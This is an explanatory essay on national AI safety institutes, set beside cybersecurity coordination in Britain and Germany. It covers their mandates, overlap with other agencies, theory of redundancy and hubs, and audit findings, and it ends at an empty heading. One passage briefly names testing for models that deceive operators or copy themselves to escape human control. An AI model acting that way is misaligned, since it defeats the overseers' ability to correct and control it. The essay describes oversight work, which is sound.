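# National AI safety institutes: coordinating hub or one more agency?

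## What do AI safety institutes do, and which bodies were there before them?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises government on them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By the autumn of 2026 about a dozen governments had one, including some that don't have "safety" in their names. The British one is now called a "security" institute, and the American one uses neither "safety" nor "security" in its title.

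Governments that set up AI safety institutes generally already had a cybersecurity agency, regulators for telecoms and consumer products, a national standards organisation and public research centres. A small number of companies, the developers, own most of the models. A new institute can help all of these bodies work together, but it can also give them one more office to consult and duplicate work that one of them already does.

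### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the three earliest institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. All three were part of government, relied on technical experts and had a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. They had no regulatory powers, so they could not fine a company or block the release of a model. The paper groups their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation a part of all three.

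An evaluation is a set of tests that shows what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas its institute would test. The institute would check whether a model could help people with bad intentions, such as cybercriminals or would-be makers of weapons, and whether it could harm society, including through biased output and manipulation. It would also attack the safeguards that developers build in, and look for signs that a model could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. A developer that receives an alarming result from such a body may therefore still release the model, unless some other authority has the power to object.

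Much of the institutes' research supports their testing. Evaluators can underestimate a model by failing to draw out what it can do, and the British institute studied this problem in one of its early projects. It also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institutes also write guidance, which is the part of their job closest to standards work. In 2024 the American institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, covering which threats to consider, how to set risk thresholds and how to protect a model from theft.

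The institutes also pass on information. When the British institute opened, developers had no clear channel for telling the state what they knew, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another. The UK government thought the institute could become a "trusted intermediary" between them, and also planned for it to share what it learned with a risk unit in its parent ministry. Of the institutes' roles, this one matters most for coordination and is the furthest from a laboratory's ordinary work.

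AI safety institutes vary widely in size and ambition. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/25. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations. Only the British institute had published substantial evaluation results by the autumn of 2024.

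### From the first institutes to late 2026

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on AI models that the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce became the institute that November, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise the institute pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the company publishes it. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024.

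On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which committed them to support AI safety institutes and build networks between those institutes. The statement described an institute's work loosely, as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance" (quoted in Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026), so a government could do only one of the three and still count.

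The network launched six months later, when its members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the date of its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members, but according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States announced in September that the last place would go to Kenya, which had not signed.

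In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Kore and Dhawan write that its remit also narrowed to exclude bias and freedom of speech, though it still covered weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that its revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven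 forward*.

Cooperation continued under the new names. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego that same month, and NIST (2026), the US standards and measurement agency that houses CAISI, reported that it would keep taking part while arguing for US interests. By the time the network met again in Seoul in July 2026, it had finished its first joint guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the launch. The list does not include India, which has an institute, or Germany, which formally opened one on 31 August 2026 around two existing agencies.

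### The bodies already in the field

The older bodies differ mainly in what each alone can do. Germany is a convenient example because it has access to all of them.

A **standards body**, such as the international organisation ISO or Germany's DIN, brings together experts from companies, governments and universities to agree on a text. These texts may define terminology or cover management processes, measurement methods, product tests or the connections between systems. An institute can write a good test procedure alone, but it cannot get competing firms in many countries to accept the procedure as their own, which a standards body can. Araujo and colleagues report that critics have nonetheless seen redundancy, since institutes and standards bodies both write down how people should test AI.

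A **cybersecurity agency** collects reports of software flaws and attacks, warns the people who run the affected systems and helps them recover. Germany's is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It has established relationships with the people who defend computer networks, which a new institute would need years to build. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the BSI also has its own enforcement powers in information security.

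A **telecom regulator** supervises the companies that run networks and can impose duties on them. Germany's regulator, the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), also covers energy and other networks. It oversees the infrastructure that AI systems run on and that an attacker might use AI to disrupt.

A **market surveillance authority** enforces the EU AI Act on products and systems in its own country. It can demand documents, order a company to correct a product and, ultimately, take the product off the market. In Germany, BNetzA is also the central body for this enforcement, so one agency holds both roles.

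The **EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, is the hardest of the older bodies to tell apart from an institute. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and takes part in the international network. But unlike the British institute, which only reports the results of its tests, the Office can also enforce the AI Act against the companies that make those models, so its tests can lead to legal orders.

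**Research centres**, such as the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) or the CISPA centre for information security, can study a question for years without pressure to give a minister an answer. They also train many of the people other organisations in the field want to hire.

Finally, the **developer** has the model, and only the developer can retrain it, hold it back or give outsiders access before release. In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies. The UK government said it set up its institute partly because nobody outside could verify the results.

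An institute shares most of its features with the bodies on this list. Cybersecurity agencies also handle secret material, universities also employ AI specialists, and the EU AI Office also tests models. An institute is unusual in combining three features: its technical staff study the most capable models full time, it has access to the state's sensitive knowledge about weapons and attacks, and it has no power to punish the companies whose models it tests.

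### One finding and its claimants

Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. This scenario is realistic. The Decoder reports that the British institute drew international attention for testing the security risks of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before their release, and that the possible use of Mythos against German banks set off a public debate there.

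The cybersecurity agency needs the specific flaws, quickly and in confidence, so that someone can repair the software before attackers learn of them. The telecom regulator needs to know whether phone and power companies run that software. The EU AI Office is less concerned with the individual flaws than with whether the developer assessed and reduced the risk as the AI Act requires. A market surveillance authority would look at products that other firms have built on the model. The standards body wants only the test method, in a form it can publish, and researchers want enough detail to repeat the experiment. The developer would prefer to hear everything first and have very little of it made public.

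All of these demands are reasonable, but no single report can satisfy them. The agency's need for secrecy conflicts with the standards committee's need for an open text. The regulator may want evidence that counts against the company that gave the testers access. If nobody decides beforehand who receives what, the result will probably be overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion over who must respond, as Wählisch fears for Germany.

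### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

People who complain about "too many agencies" often run several different conditions together. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had to separate them, because the law requires it to report every year on duplicate work in government. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) gives these definitions:

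- **Fragmentation**: more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need, and there are opportunities to improve the service.
- **Overlap**: several agencies have similar goals, carry out similar activities or serve similar people.
- **Duplication**: two or more agencies carry out the same activities, or provide the same services to the same people.

The second half of the definition of fragmentation implies that something could be better, although GAO says the definitions do not show whether the effects are good or bad. It is clearer to drop that clause and use "fragmentation" to mean only that several public bodies work in one broad field, whether or not they repeat each other's work. Whether fragmentation does harm is then a separate question, and the answer can differ from case to case.

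By this measure AI is a fragmented field almost everywhere, and much of the apparent duplication is overlap. In 2024, for example, NIST housed the American institute and a separate programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, both of which planned to evaluate models. Their activities were similar, but calling them duplicates would require evidence that they meant to run the same tests for the same users. GAO does treat fragmentation and overlap as warnings, and calls them "harbingers of duplication".

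GAO's work on product safety shows that dividing a field among agencies can have very different results. Eight federal agencies shared oversight of product safety in 2014. The road safety agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission both regulated certain infant carriers that parents also use in cars, and officials thought the mix of expertise made oversight more complete. But for some recreational boating equipment, it was unclear whether the Commission or the Coast Guard was in charge. Coast Guard officials said they seldom needed to speak to the Commission and did so informally. GAO warned that unsafe products might go unregulated, a risk that is arguably worse than duplicated work.

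GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a newer case, in which thirteen agencies had overlapping programmes against consumer scams but no common strategy and no joint effort to count victims. GAO recommended that the FBI, one of the thirteen, lead the others in writing a strategy, and did not call for a new agency.

### A roof with interfaces

That recommendation would make the FBI a hub, a body through which others exchange information, divide up work or reach outside partners. A hub can be an existing body and doesn't need authority over the others, but it does need interfaces. An interface is a defined link between two bodies that sets out who passes what to whom, under which rules, and with what duty to respond. The Coast Guard's occasional conversations with the Commission were not an interface, because they depended on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to call. For the software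 flaws, an interface might require the institute to pass any unrepaired flaw to the cybersecurity agency within a day, and the agency to report back on what it had done.

Kevin Baum sits on the executive board of the German research centre CERTAIN and helped write an early plan for a German institute. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* he warns against simply building another centre and so adding to the fragmentation. He argues that the new structure "must be a roof with interfaces" to standardisation, the frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models), German industry, science, authorities such as the BSI and BNetzA, and politics and administration. He does not name the EU AI Office, although its testing comes closest to an institute's own. Nearly everyone on his list already has their own staff, budget and obligations, and the image of a roof leaves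 open what any of them would owe the institute.

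## When does an extra body help, and when does it get in the way?

A body set up to coordinate existing agencies is itself one more body. Scholars of public organisation have argued since the 1960s about whether extra bodies waste money or protect against mistakes, mostly using evidence from fields much older than AI. Biber (2012), a law professor at Berkeley, expects that the underlying question of how far to lump decisions together will never go away.

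### Two testers instead of one

The classic defence of overlap between agencies comes from the American political scientist Martin Landau, who borrowed it from engineering in 1969. Engineers install spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one part fails. Landau thought administrators were wrong to treat every overlap as waste, because any agency can fail and a second one working on the same problem may catch what the first misses.

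A second body could catch many of the dangers that the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities and misses 30% of those abilities. If a second tester also misses 30%, and its misses are independent of the first's, both would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The second tester would therefore cut missed abilities by 70%.

Most of that gain depends on the testers being independent. Two teams that use the same benchmarks, hire from the same few companies and get the same limited access to a model will tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose their results always match in half of all cases and are independent in the other half. Both then miss the danger 19.5% of the time (half of 30% plus half of 9%), which halves the benefit of the second tester. If they share all their errors, the government pays twice and still misses 30%. Joint guidance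 from the international network of institutes makes results easier to compare, but it could also spread the same blind spots.

The value of a second tester also depends on what happens when the two disagree. The 9% figure assumes that somebody acts if either tester raises an alarm. If nobody acts until both agree, the pair fails whenever either tester misses, which happens 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 30% for a single tester. But acting on any alarm leads to more false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, the two will flag 19% between them.

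Another weakness in Landau's argument is that agencies, unlike machine parts, might slacken when they have a backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies may disagree with the principal about policy, and they choose how hard to work. Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies' preferences differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the principal wants, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each can leave the work to another.

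In the invented example, the second tester stops adding protection once both have relaxed enough to miss 55% of dangers each. Together they then miss about 30%, the same as one diligent tester at half the price. Something similar could happen without laziness if an institute skips tests for biological weapons because it believes that the developer or a foreign partner has done them. Japan's plan to draw on its partners' evaluations is a reasonable way to divide work, but it doesn't give anyone a second check. A government that wants a second check would have to ask both testers to record their results before they see each other's.

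Overlap between agencies also burdens the organizations that deal with them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China. They found that redundancy among government bodies was associated with a heavier administrative burden, although the relationship was not linear. Their setting differs greatly from AI testing, but the same mechanism is plausible there. A developer that gives three public bodies access to an unreleased model may have to prepare three secure environments and answer three sets of questions. If access is voluntary, the developer can respond by offering less access.

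### Why merging the agencies rarely settles the matter

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, object to the word "redundancy", because agencies that share a field usually do different things in it. The two law professors distinguish four arrangements in American law:

- Two agencies have essentially the same function. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law.
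- Agencies do closely related work on different products. One sets safety standards for meat and poultry, another for most other food.
- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate on a particular task, as park managers and border police do on federal land near the frontier.
- Several agencies must all approve the same project, such as a power line across federal land, so any one of them can stop it.

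Most of the bodies around an AI safety institute fit the third arrangement, since they have different missions and need one another only for certain tasks. Another public tester, such as the EU AI Office, is closer to the first. Removing duplication would therefore change little. The bigger problem is probably agencies that depend on each other's information but have no settled way to get it.

Freeman and Rossi accept that merging agencies is sometimes the right cure, but they doubt that it works in general. Agencies, their clients and their oversight committees all defend the existing arrangement. Even after the financial crisis, Congress kept separate regulators for securities and futures, despite proposals to merge them.

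The major exception is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created from dozens of agencies after the attacks of September 2001. Disputes over who handled drug trafficking and immigration persisted, and GAO warned that they could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers. A merger can move a dispute between agencies into a single agency without resolving it. It can also end useful competition and remove the insurance that Landau valued.

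Some agencies should stay separate. In American workplace safety, one agency writes the standards and inspects employers, while a separate commission hears employers' objections. Close coordination would defeat the purpose of separating them. An institute that depends on developers' trust may need some distance from regulators for a related reason.

### Tools that need no new body

Officials in different agencies already talk to each other, and any new arrangement has to improve on that. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, American agencies start most of their joint policymaking voluntarily. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials who met over lunch for twenty-five years to swap expertise and work on shared problems. Such informal contact takes few resources and can last, but it gives nobody a fixed responsibility and is hard for outsiders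 to see.

The more formal tools come in four groups: duties to consult, written agreements, joint rule-making and direction from the centre.

**Duties to consult** vary widely in strength. At the weak end, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies under American law before it registers a pesticide. A stricter provision requires an agency to ask but lets it ignore the answer. The EPA has a stricter duty still when it writes pesticide rules, because it must publish the comments it receives in time from the agriculture and health departments, along with its reply. The federal energy regulator has an even heavier duty when it licenses a hydroelectric dam. It must follow the recommendations of other interested federal agencies unless they conflict with the law, and it must publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. At the strong end, an agency needs another agency's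 consent.

These gradations help define the "duty to respond" that an interface should include. An institute could have a right to speak, a right to a reasoned reply, or a right to have its recommendation stand unless the regulator shows why it should not. The last two seem to suit a body with no enforcement powers, because they make a warning hard to ignore while avoiding the veto that produced the 51% figure above. Publishing the reply is difficult when the warning concerns a secret flaw, but the reply could go to a minister or a parliamentary committee instead.

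**Written agreements** between agencies are probably the most common tool. They are usually short, often under ten pages, and courts generally can't enforce them, but they can be precise. In 2005, the federal energy regulator and the futures market regulator agreed on how the energy regulator could request confidential trading data from the futures regulator and with whom it could then share the data. An institute that holds developers' secrets would need similar rules.

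An agreement between agencies can also fail to change how they work. To reduce delays to new power lines, Congress told the Department of Energy in 2005 to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year that put the department in the lead, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed a second agreement, which set a timetable, required a single shared record and, for lines on federal land, gave the lead to the departments that managed the land. Freeman and Rossi conclude that agreements may need a central coordinator when agencies are reluctant. The episode also suggests that naming a coordinator is not enough, since the first agreement had already done so.

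**Joint rule-making** commits agencies to working together more closely. In 2009 American carmakers faced three sets of standards, from the EPA, the road safety agency and California. The two federal agencies then wrote a joint rule. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and reconciled the models they used to estimate the cost of new technology. Freeman worked in the White House at the time on several of the policies the article describes, so she isn't a neutral source. But GAO also studied the case and found that each agency had contributed significantly to both sets of federal standards. This much effort makes sense only for important rules, and joint rules made up 3.9% of American federal rules in 2010.

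**Direction from the centre** comes from the president's offices, which can press agencies to agree and sometimes decide between them. After the financial crisis, Congress also created a council of financial regulators that can help settle disputes among its members. Freeman and Rossi think joint policymaking needs a final arbiter of this sort where conflict is high. An AI safety institute could hardly do this for a regulator with its own legal powers unless a ministry or the head of government backed it.

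ACUS, the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, later proposed reforms to the first three of these tools. Governments can use any of the four without creating a new body. An extra body is therefore justified only if it does work that nobody does yet, such as testing frontier models, or makes coordination easier.

### Who runs the network?

The reduction in links from a hub is easy to overestimate, because it depends on the other bodies no longer dealing with one another directly. Six bodies form 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and a seventh joining as an equal raises the number to 21. If the seventh is a hub and the six deal only with it, they need six links. If they also keep their 15 old links, the total is 21, the same as if the seventh had joined as an equal.

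These are upper limits, because not every pair of bodies needs to work together. Germany's list comes to about six, counting developers as one body and research centres as another: a standards body, the BSI, the telecom regulator BNetzA, the EU AI Office, the researchers and the developers. The standards body and BNetzA may seldom need to meet over AI. A hub saves effort only if it replaces some of these contacts, and listing everyone it will "work closely with" in its founding law does not replace any of them.

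Hubs also come in more than one form. Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, describe three ways to run a network of three or more independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own goals. In the simplest, the members run the network together. In the second, one member leads, as a hospital might in a network of local health services. In the third, a separate administrative body runs the network and provides no services of its own. That body can be a single person or a full organisation with a board and staff.

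Provan and Kenis argue that four conditions decide which form is likely to work:

| Form | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by all members | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Run by a lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Run by a separate body | Moderate, with members monitoring the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

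Members who run a network together have to trust one another broadly, because nobody else will settle their disputes. They also have to meet, which becomes harder as numbers grow, and Provan and Kenis suggest that this form works best with fewer than six to eight organisations. A network run by a lead organisation needs less trust among its members, since each mainly needs a good relationship with the leader. The leader can also make decisions that the members would never agree on by themselves, although the members may not stay committed for long.

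Shared skills are those the network needs as a whole, such as settling conflicts, checking quality or dealing with outsiders. A separate body can hire people specifically for these jobs. A lead organisation has its own specialists, who may not have these skills, and it may not want to pay for more.

AI safety institutes fit badly into the division between lead organisations and separate administrative bodies. An institute that both tests models and coordinates others works like a lead organisation, because it does some of the network's work itself. But a government may create it from scratch, as it would an administrative body, so it starts without the standing that makes other organisations accept a leader. Britain's institute, by contrast, had been testing models for two years when Britain became coordinator of the international network.

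The four conditions don't all favour the same form. Adding an institute would bring the German list to about seven members, right at the limit for running the network jointly. The members' goals diverge, for instance over what to keep secret, which favours a lead organisation. But the need for rare technical skills is high, which favours a separate body. No form fits all four conditions, and Provan and Kenis expect a network to fail or change its form more often the worse the fit.

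Fifteen years later, van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, in *Modes of network governance revisited*, reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the scheme. All three forms appeared in practice, but only six studies considered all four conditions, and the reviewers call the evidence on those conditions "small and primarily anecdotal". They regard all eight of the original propositions, which Kenis helped to write, as still unverified. They also found many hybrids, but no research on which conditions suit a hybrid. Since an institute that both tests and coordinates is a hybrid, the table works better as a list of things to check than as a forecast.

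Provan and Kenis expect networks to move from shared running towards a leader or a separate body, and seldom back, though this proposition is untested. A separate body is the hardest form to undo because it has its own staff and rules. Van den Oord and colleagues cite a European network of human rights institutions that went through all three forms in this order. They also cite exceptions, including a network that moved from a single leader towards shared running while its members repaired lost trust. If the general pattern holds, a government that is unsure should begin without a separate body, because adding one later is easier than closing one.

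### One centre or several?

The best-known version of this debate for AI is about whether the world needs one central international organisation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this question using the history of other international regimes. They argued that a central body has more political weight and saves everyone the cost of attending many forums, which helps poorer countries take part. But they warned that it may be slow and brittle. It also faces a dilemma over membership, since strict rules keep countries out and rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak.

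A central body can stop countries from choosing whichever forum suits them best, but this "forum shopping" sometimes gets a stalled issue moving. It can also coordinate policy, though scattered institutions sometimes organise themselves. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that the outcome depends on the central body's design, and that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

Within a single country, an extra body can still save meetings, and this matters most to small firms and to agencies with one or two AI specialists. Slowness is still a problem, but a parliament can amend a law by majority, while a treaty usually needs the agreement of many states. The dilemma over membership mostly disappears for public agencies, because a government can order them to take part. It remains for developers who give pre-release access voluntarily, since an institute that asks them for too much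 may get nothing. Forum shopping also remains possible, because a company with several public testers available can approach the most lenient one first and quote its results to the others.

The evidence on whether agencies coordinate on their own is mixed. American agencies start most of their joint work themselves, yet the power-line agencies failed to coordinate even after Congress told them to. One reason for the difference may be that officials gain something from meeting over lunch, whereas an agency that gives up its place in a queue of permits mainly loses control.

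A national hub can become a bottleneck if every question has to go through the same ten people. Messages can also get lost on the way through it. Suppose that any link between two bodies works 90% of the time. A message sent through the hub travels over two links, so it arrives 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% for a direct message. This extra loss affects a university team that discovers a dangerous ability in a model and has to tell the institute, which then tells the cybersecurity agency. The institute's own findings avoid it because they start at the hub.

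The remedy is to keep some direct links. If the university sends its warning both directly and through the hub, and the two routes fail independently, at least one copy arrives about 98% of the time. Keeping direct links gives up part of the saving that justified the hub, so it makes sense for urgent warnings but not for routine reports.

**Capture** is harder to judge. Freeman and Rossi report the argument that dividing authority among several agencies protects against capture, because an interest group then has to lobby all of them. With a single hub, developers have only one body to lobby. Even an institute without enforcement powers may be worth capturing, because it chooses what to test and how to word the results, and other bodies may rely on both. The risk grows if it is also the only body with access to unreleased models, since nobody else can then check what it left out. But dividing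 authority doesn't guarantee protection, because small teams in six agencies may all depend on the same company for their technical information.

A hub can also be a single point of failure. If it loses its budget, its director or its political support, all of its members can lose touch with one another, whereas a broken direct link separates only two bodies. A working hub can also weaken responsibility, because each member may assume that the hub is dealing with a problem. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that American laws requiring agencies to coordinate may blur the lines of accountability to the president and give agencies more independence from him. She thinks presidential oversight can limit the damage. An institute's founding document can also help keep accountability clear by naming, for each kind of finding, the one body that has to act on it. It can also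 say whom to contact if the institute can't be reached.

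## What happened when governments faced the same choice in cybersecurity?

Governments had to organise the many agencies involved in cybersecurity more than a decade before the first AI safety institute opened. Germany set up its National Cyber Defence Centre (Cyber-Abwehrzentrum) in 2011, where agencies meet but keep their own staff and legal powers. Britain moved several teams into one organisation, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which started work in 2016. Auditors later examined cybersecurity policy in both countries but did not isolate the effect of either design.

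### Britain adds bodies, then merges them

The fullest public account of the NCSC's origins is Robert Hannigan's *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019). Hannigan ran GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, when the government created the centre inside it, so he is partly judging his own work. He recalls that at the end of the 2000s, about 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cybersecurity. They advised the government, companies and the public, but very few of their officials had deep technical skills. It was also unclear which body would handle a given attack.

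The government first responded by adding more bodies. Its 2009 strategy created a policy office in the Cabinet Office and an operations centre at GCHQ. It added a centre for assessing cyber threats and a partnership for sharing information with companies in 2013, then a national emergency response team, CERT-UK, in 2014. Each had a sensible purpose, but companies had more offices to deal with. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained to Hannigan and to the chancellor, George Osborne, that industry was getting advice from too many parts of government.

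One option was to put all the bodies in the same place under a coordinating mechanism, as Australia was doing. Many departments liked this because they would keep control of their own areas, but ministers wanted something more ambitious. The minister responsible promised that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would end up "simplifying the current complex structures", as ITPro's *Government takes fight to hackers with National Cyber Security Centre* reported. The NCSC grew out of GCHQ's information security arm and absorbed CERT-UK, the threat assessment centre and the cyber team at MI5, the domestic security service, that advised operators of critical infrastructure. Hannigan thinks MI5's willingness to give up its team persuaded other departments to accept losses of their own. By 2019 the NCSC had around 740 staff.

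Ministers saw GCHQ as the obvious home for a national cybersecurity body because most of the government's specialists already worked there and it held secret intelligence about attackers. David Cameron, the prime minister, had noticed that many departments attended meetings after an incident but that most of the questions went to GCHQ. Foreign intelligence services could also share data with a part of GCHQ more easily than with a new civil service office.

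An intelligence agency is still an odd home for a body that has to talk to the whole economy. The NCSC therefore put its headquarters in a commercial building in central London, where most of the work is unclassified, and kept several hundred staff in GCHQ's secure buildings. It brought in staff on secondment from companies, and its experts explained their advice in public blogs, mostly without giving their names. Some people in government feared that companies would avoid it after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, says industry was universally in favour, but sceptical companies may not have complained to him.

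The NCSC advises regulators rather than acting as one, although some people suggested that it should regulate. Its founders thought that each sector's regulator understood its industry better, and that companies would share less with a body that could punish them. For example, the centre can help the Information Commissioner's Office judge whether a company took reasonable steps to protect personal data, but the Office handles enforcement. The police also stayed separate, because their independence ruled out putting officers under the NCSC's command. The National Crime Agency works closely with the centre but keeps its own leadership.

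Britain's merger brought together technical advice, threat assessment and the response to major incidents, but Hannigan's chart of responsibilities still shows eight departments with a role in cyber policy. Accountability also stayed complicated. The NCSC's chief executive reported to the director of GCHQ, who reported to the foreign secretary, while a Cabinet Office minister had lead responsibility for the centre and answered to Parliament for it.

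### What the British auditors could see

In 2019 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported on the wider programme that included the NCSC (*Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme*). The programme had £1.3 billion for 2016 to 2021 and 12 objectives. All the supporting projects were on track for three of the objectives, at least 80% were on track for eight, and fewer than 80% were on track for the remaining one.

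Despite this respectable record, the Cabinet Office, which coordinated the programme, expected to achieve only one of the projects' 12 intended strategic outcomes by 2021, according to Public Finance's *Cyber security goals hampered by lack of funds, warns NAO* (2019). Agencies can evidently deliver most of their projects on time without the country reaching its goals. The National Audit Office pointed out that the government had also made it harder to choose where to spend by treating all 12 outcomes as equally important.

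The National Audit Office was more positive about coordination. It found that the programme gave the government a focal point for its cyber work, and Computer Weekly's *National Cyber Security Programme at risk of missing targets* lists the founding of the NCSC among the programme's notable successes. But according to UKAuthority's *NAO calls for changes to National Cyber Security Programme*, the auditors wanted the next strategy, for the years after 2021, to show more clearly which activities should receive central funding and which were departments' core work. The merger had given companies a main point of contact, but it hadn't settled how the rest of government would divide the work.

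Parliament has found it hard to establish what the centre costs. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy questioned the NCSC's chief executive about money and staff in 2018, but Hannigan says the exact breakdown of funding remained unclear, partly because some of it comes from the budget that the intelligence services share. A separate committee, which oversees those services, scrutinises the secret part of the centre's work. Drawing on GCHQ's expertise therefore meant some loss of public scrutiny.

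The NCSC's workload is easier to measure. It dealt with about 600 major incidents in its first year, more than its founders had expected. The UK government's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016–2021 Progress Report* (2020) counts over 600 incidents in 2019 and over 700 in 2020, and almost 1,200 organisations that received support. Victims clearly use the centre, but these figures don't show whether attacks do less damage as a result. Hannigan concedes that good measures of cybersecurity are hard to collect.

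### Germany gives its agencies a table

The German centre sits inside the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, in Bonn, but it isn't an agency itself and no law established it. Sven Herpig and Clara Bredenbrock (2019), in *Cybersicherheitspolitik in Deutschland*, describe it as a platform for information and cooperation that rests on agreements between its members. They list ten:

- the BSI, the civil protection office and the financial regulator
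- the federal criminal police, the federal police and the customs investigators
- the domestic, foreign and military intelligence services
- the armed forces.

Each member sends liaison officers, some permanently and others only when needed. The BSI supplied the largest group, with eight people. The officers meet daily to discuss the situation and form working groups for longer tasks under a steering committee. They produce a daily report, an annual report and case analyses, and send recommendations to a higher-level cyber policy council. The individual agencies remain responsible for any action.

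Getting ten agencies to share what they know has proved difficult, partly for legal reasons. The police must open an investigation when they learn of a crime, whereas an intelligence service may prefer to keep quiet and watch the attacker. German law also requires the police and the intelligence services to stay separate. An official who shares a sensitive case therefore cannot be sure what the other agencies will be required to do with it. In the early days the exchange ran largely in one direction, with about 98% of the information coming from the BSI.

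The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) examined the centre in 2014, and journalists obtained its confidential assessment. According to the summary in Langner's *Germany's fake cyber defense exposed* (2014), the centre's only scheduled activity was a daily discussion, and the auditors suggested closing the centre. Herpig and Bredenbrock report that the auditors also found that the centre had too few resources for its stated goals and could not tell what would happen during an attack.

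Herpig and Bredenbrock consider much of this criticism fair but blame some of it on the name. A "defence centre" sounds as though it fights off attacks, but nobody gave it the means to do so. Its purpose was to bring the agencies together in a forum, which Germany had lacked. The two researchers find it hard to judge how well the centre has done even that, because the public knows little about how its members work together.

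The government has considered reform ever since. Its 2016 strategy promised the centre its own analytical abilities and an up-to-date picture of the threats. In 2019, after someone published private data about members of parliament and others, the government discussed a "Cyber-AZ Plus" with closer links to the federal states and selected companies. Herpig and Bredenbrock supported the idea, but wanted the centre to have a founding law and to stay at the BSI, which has no duty to prosecute and no interest in hiding what it knows. The 2021 strategy again aimed to develop the centre. One of its measures of success was that officials should handle incidents "quickly and effectively", but it gave no baseline or target for this.

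The auditors returned to the subject in the Bundesrechnungshof's *Cybersicherheit* (2025), a report to parliament's budget committee. They found that nobody had demonstrated the centre's added value. Their strongest evidence comes from a two-day crisis exercise in 2023 that simulated a cyberattack on the government. The centre raised its alert level at the start and informed the interior ministry's crisis team, but the team never involved the centre directly during the exercise.

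The ministries replied that the centre is a platform without powers of its own and that its member agencies had taken part under their own legal duties. This is a reasonable description of the design, but it leaves unclear what the centre is for in a crisis. The auditors also found a clear risk of duplication, because both the BSI and the centre had to compile an overall picture of the cyber threat. The ministries said they still had to clarify the centre's role in this work. The coalition agreement of 2025 promised to develop the centre once more.

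### Counting the bodies

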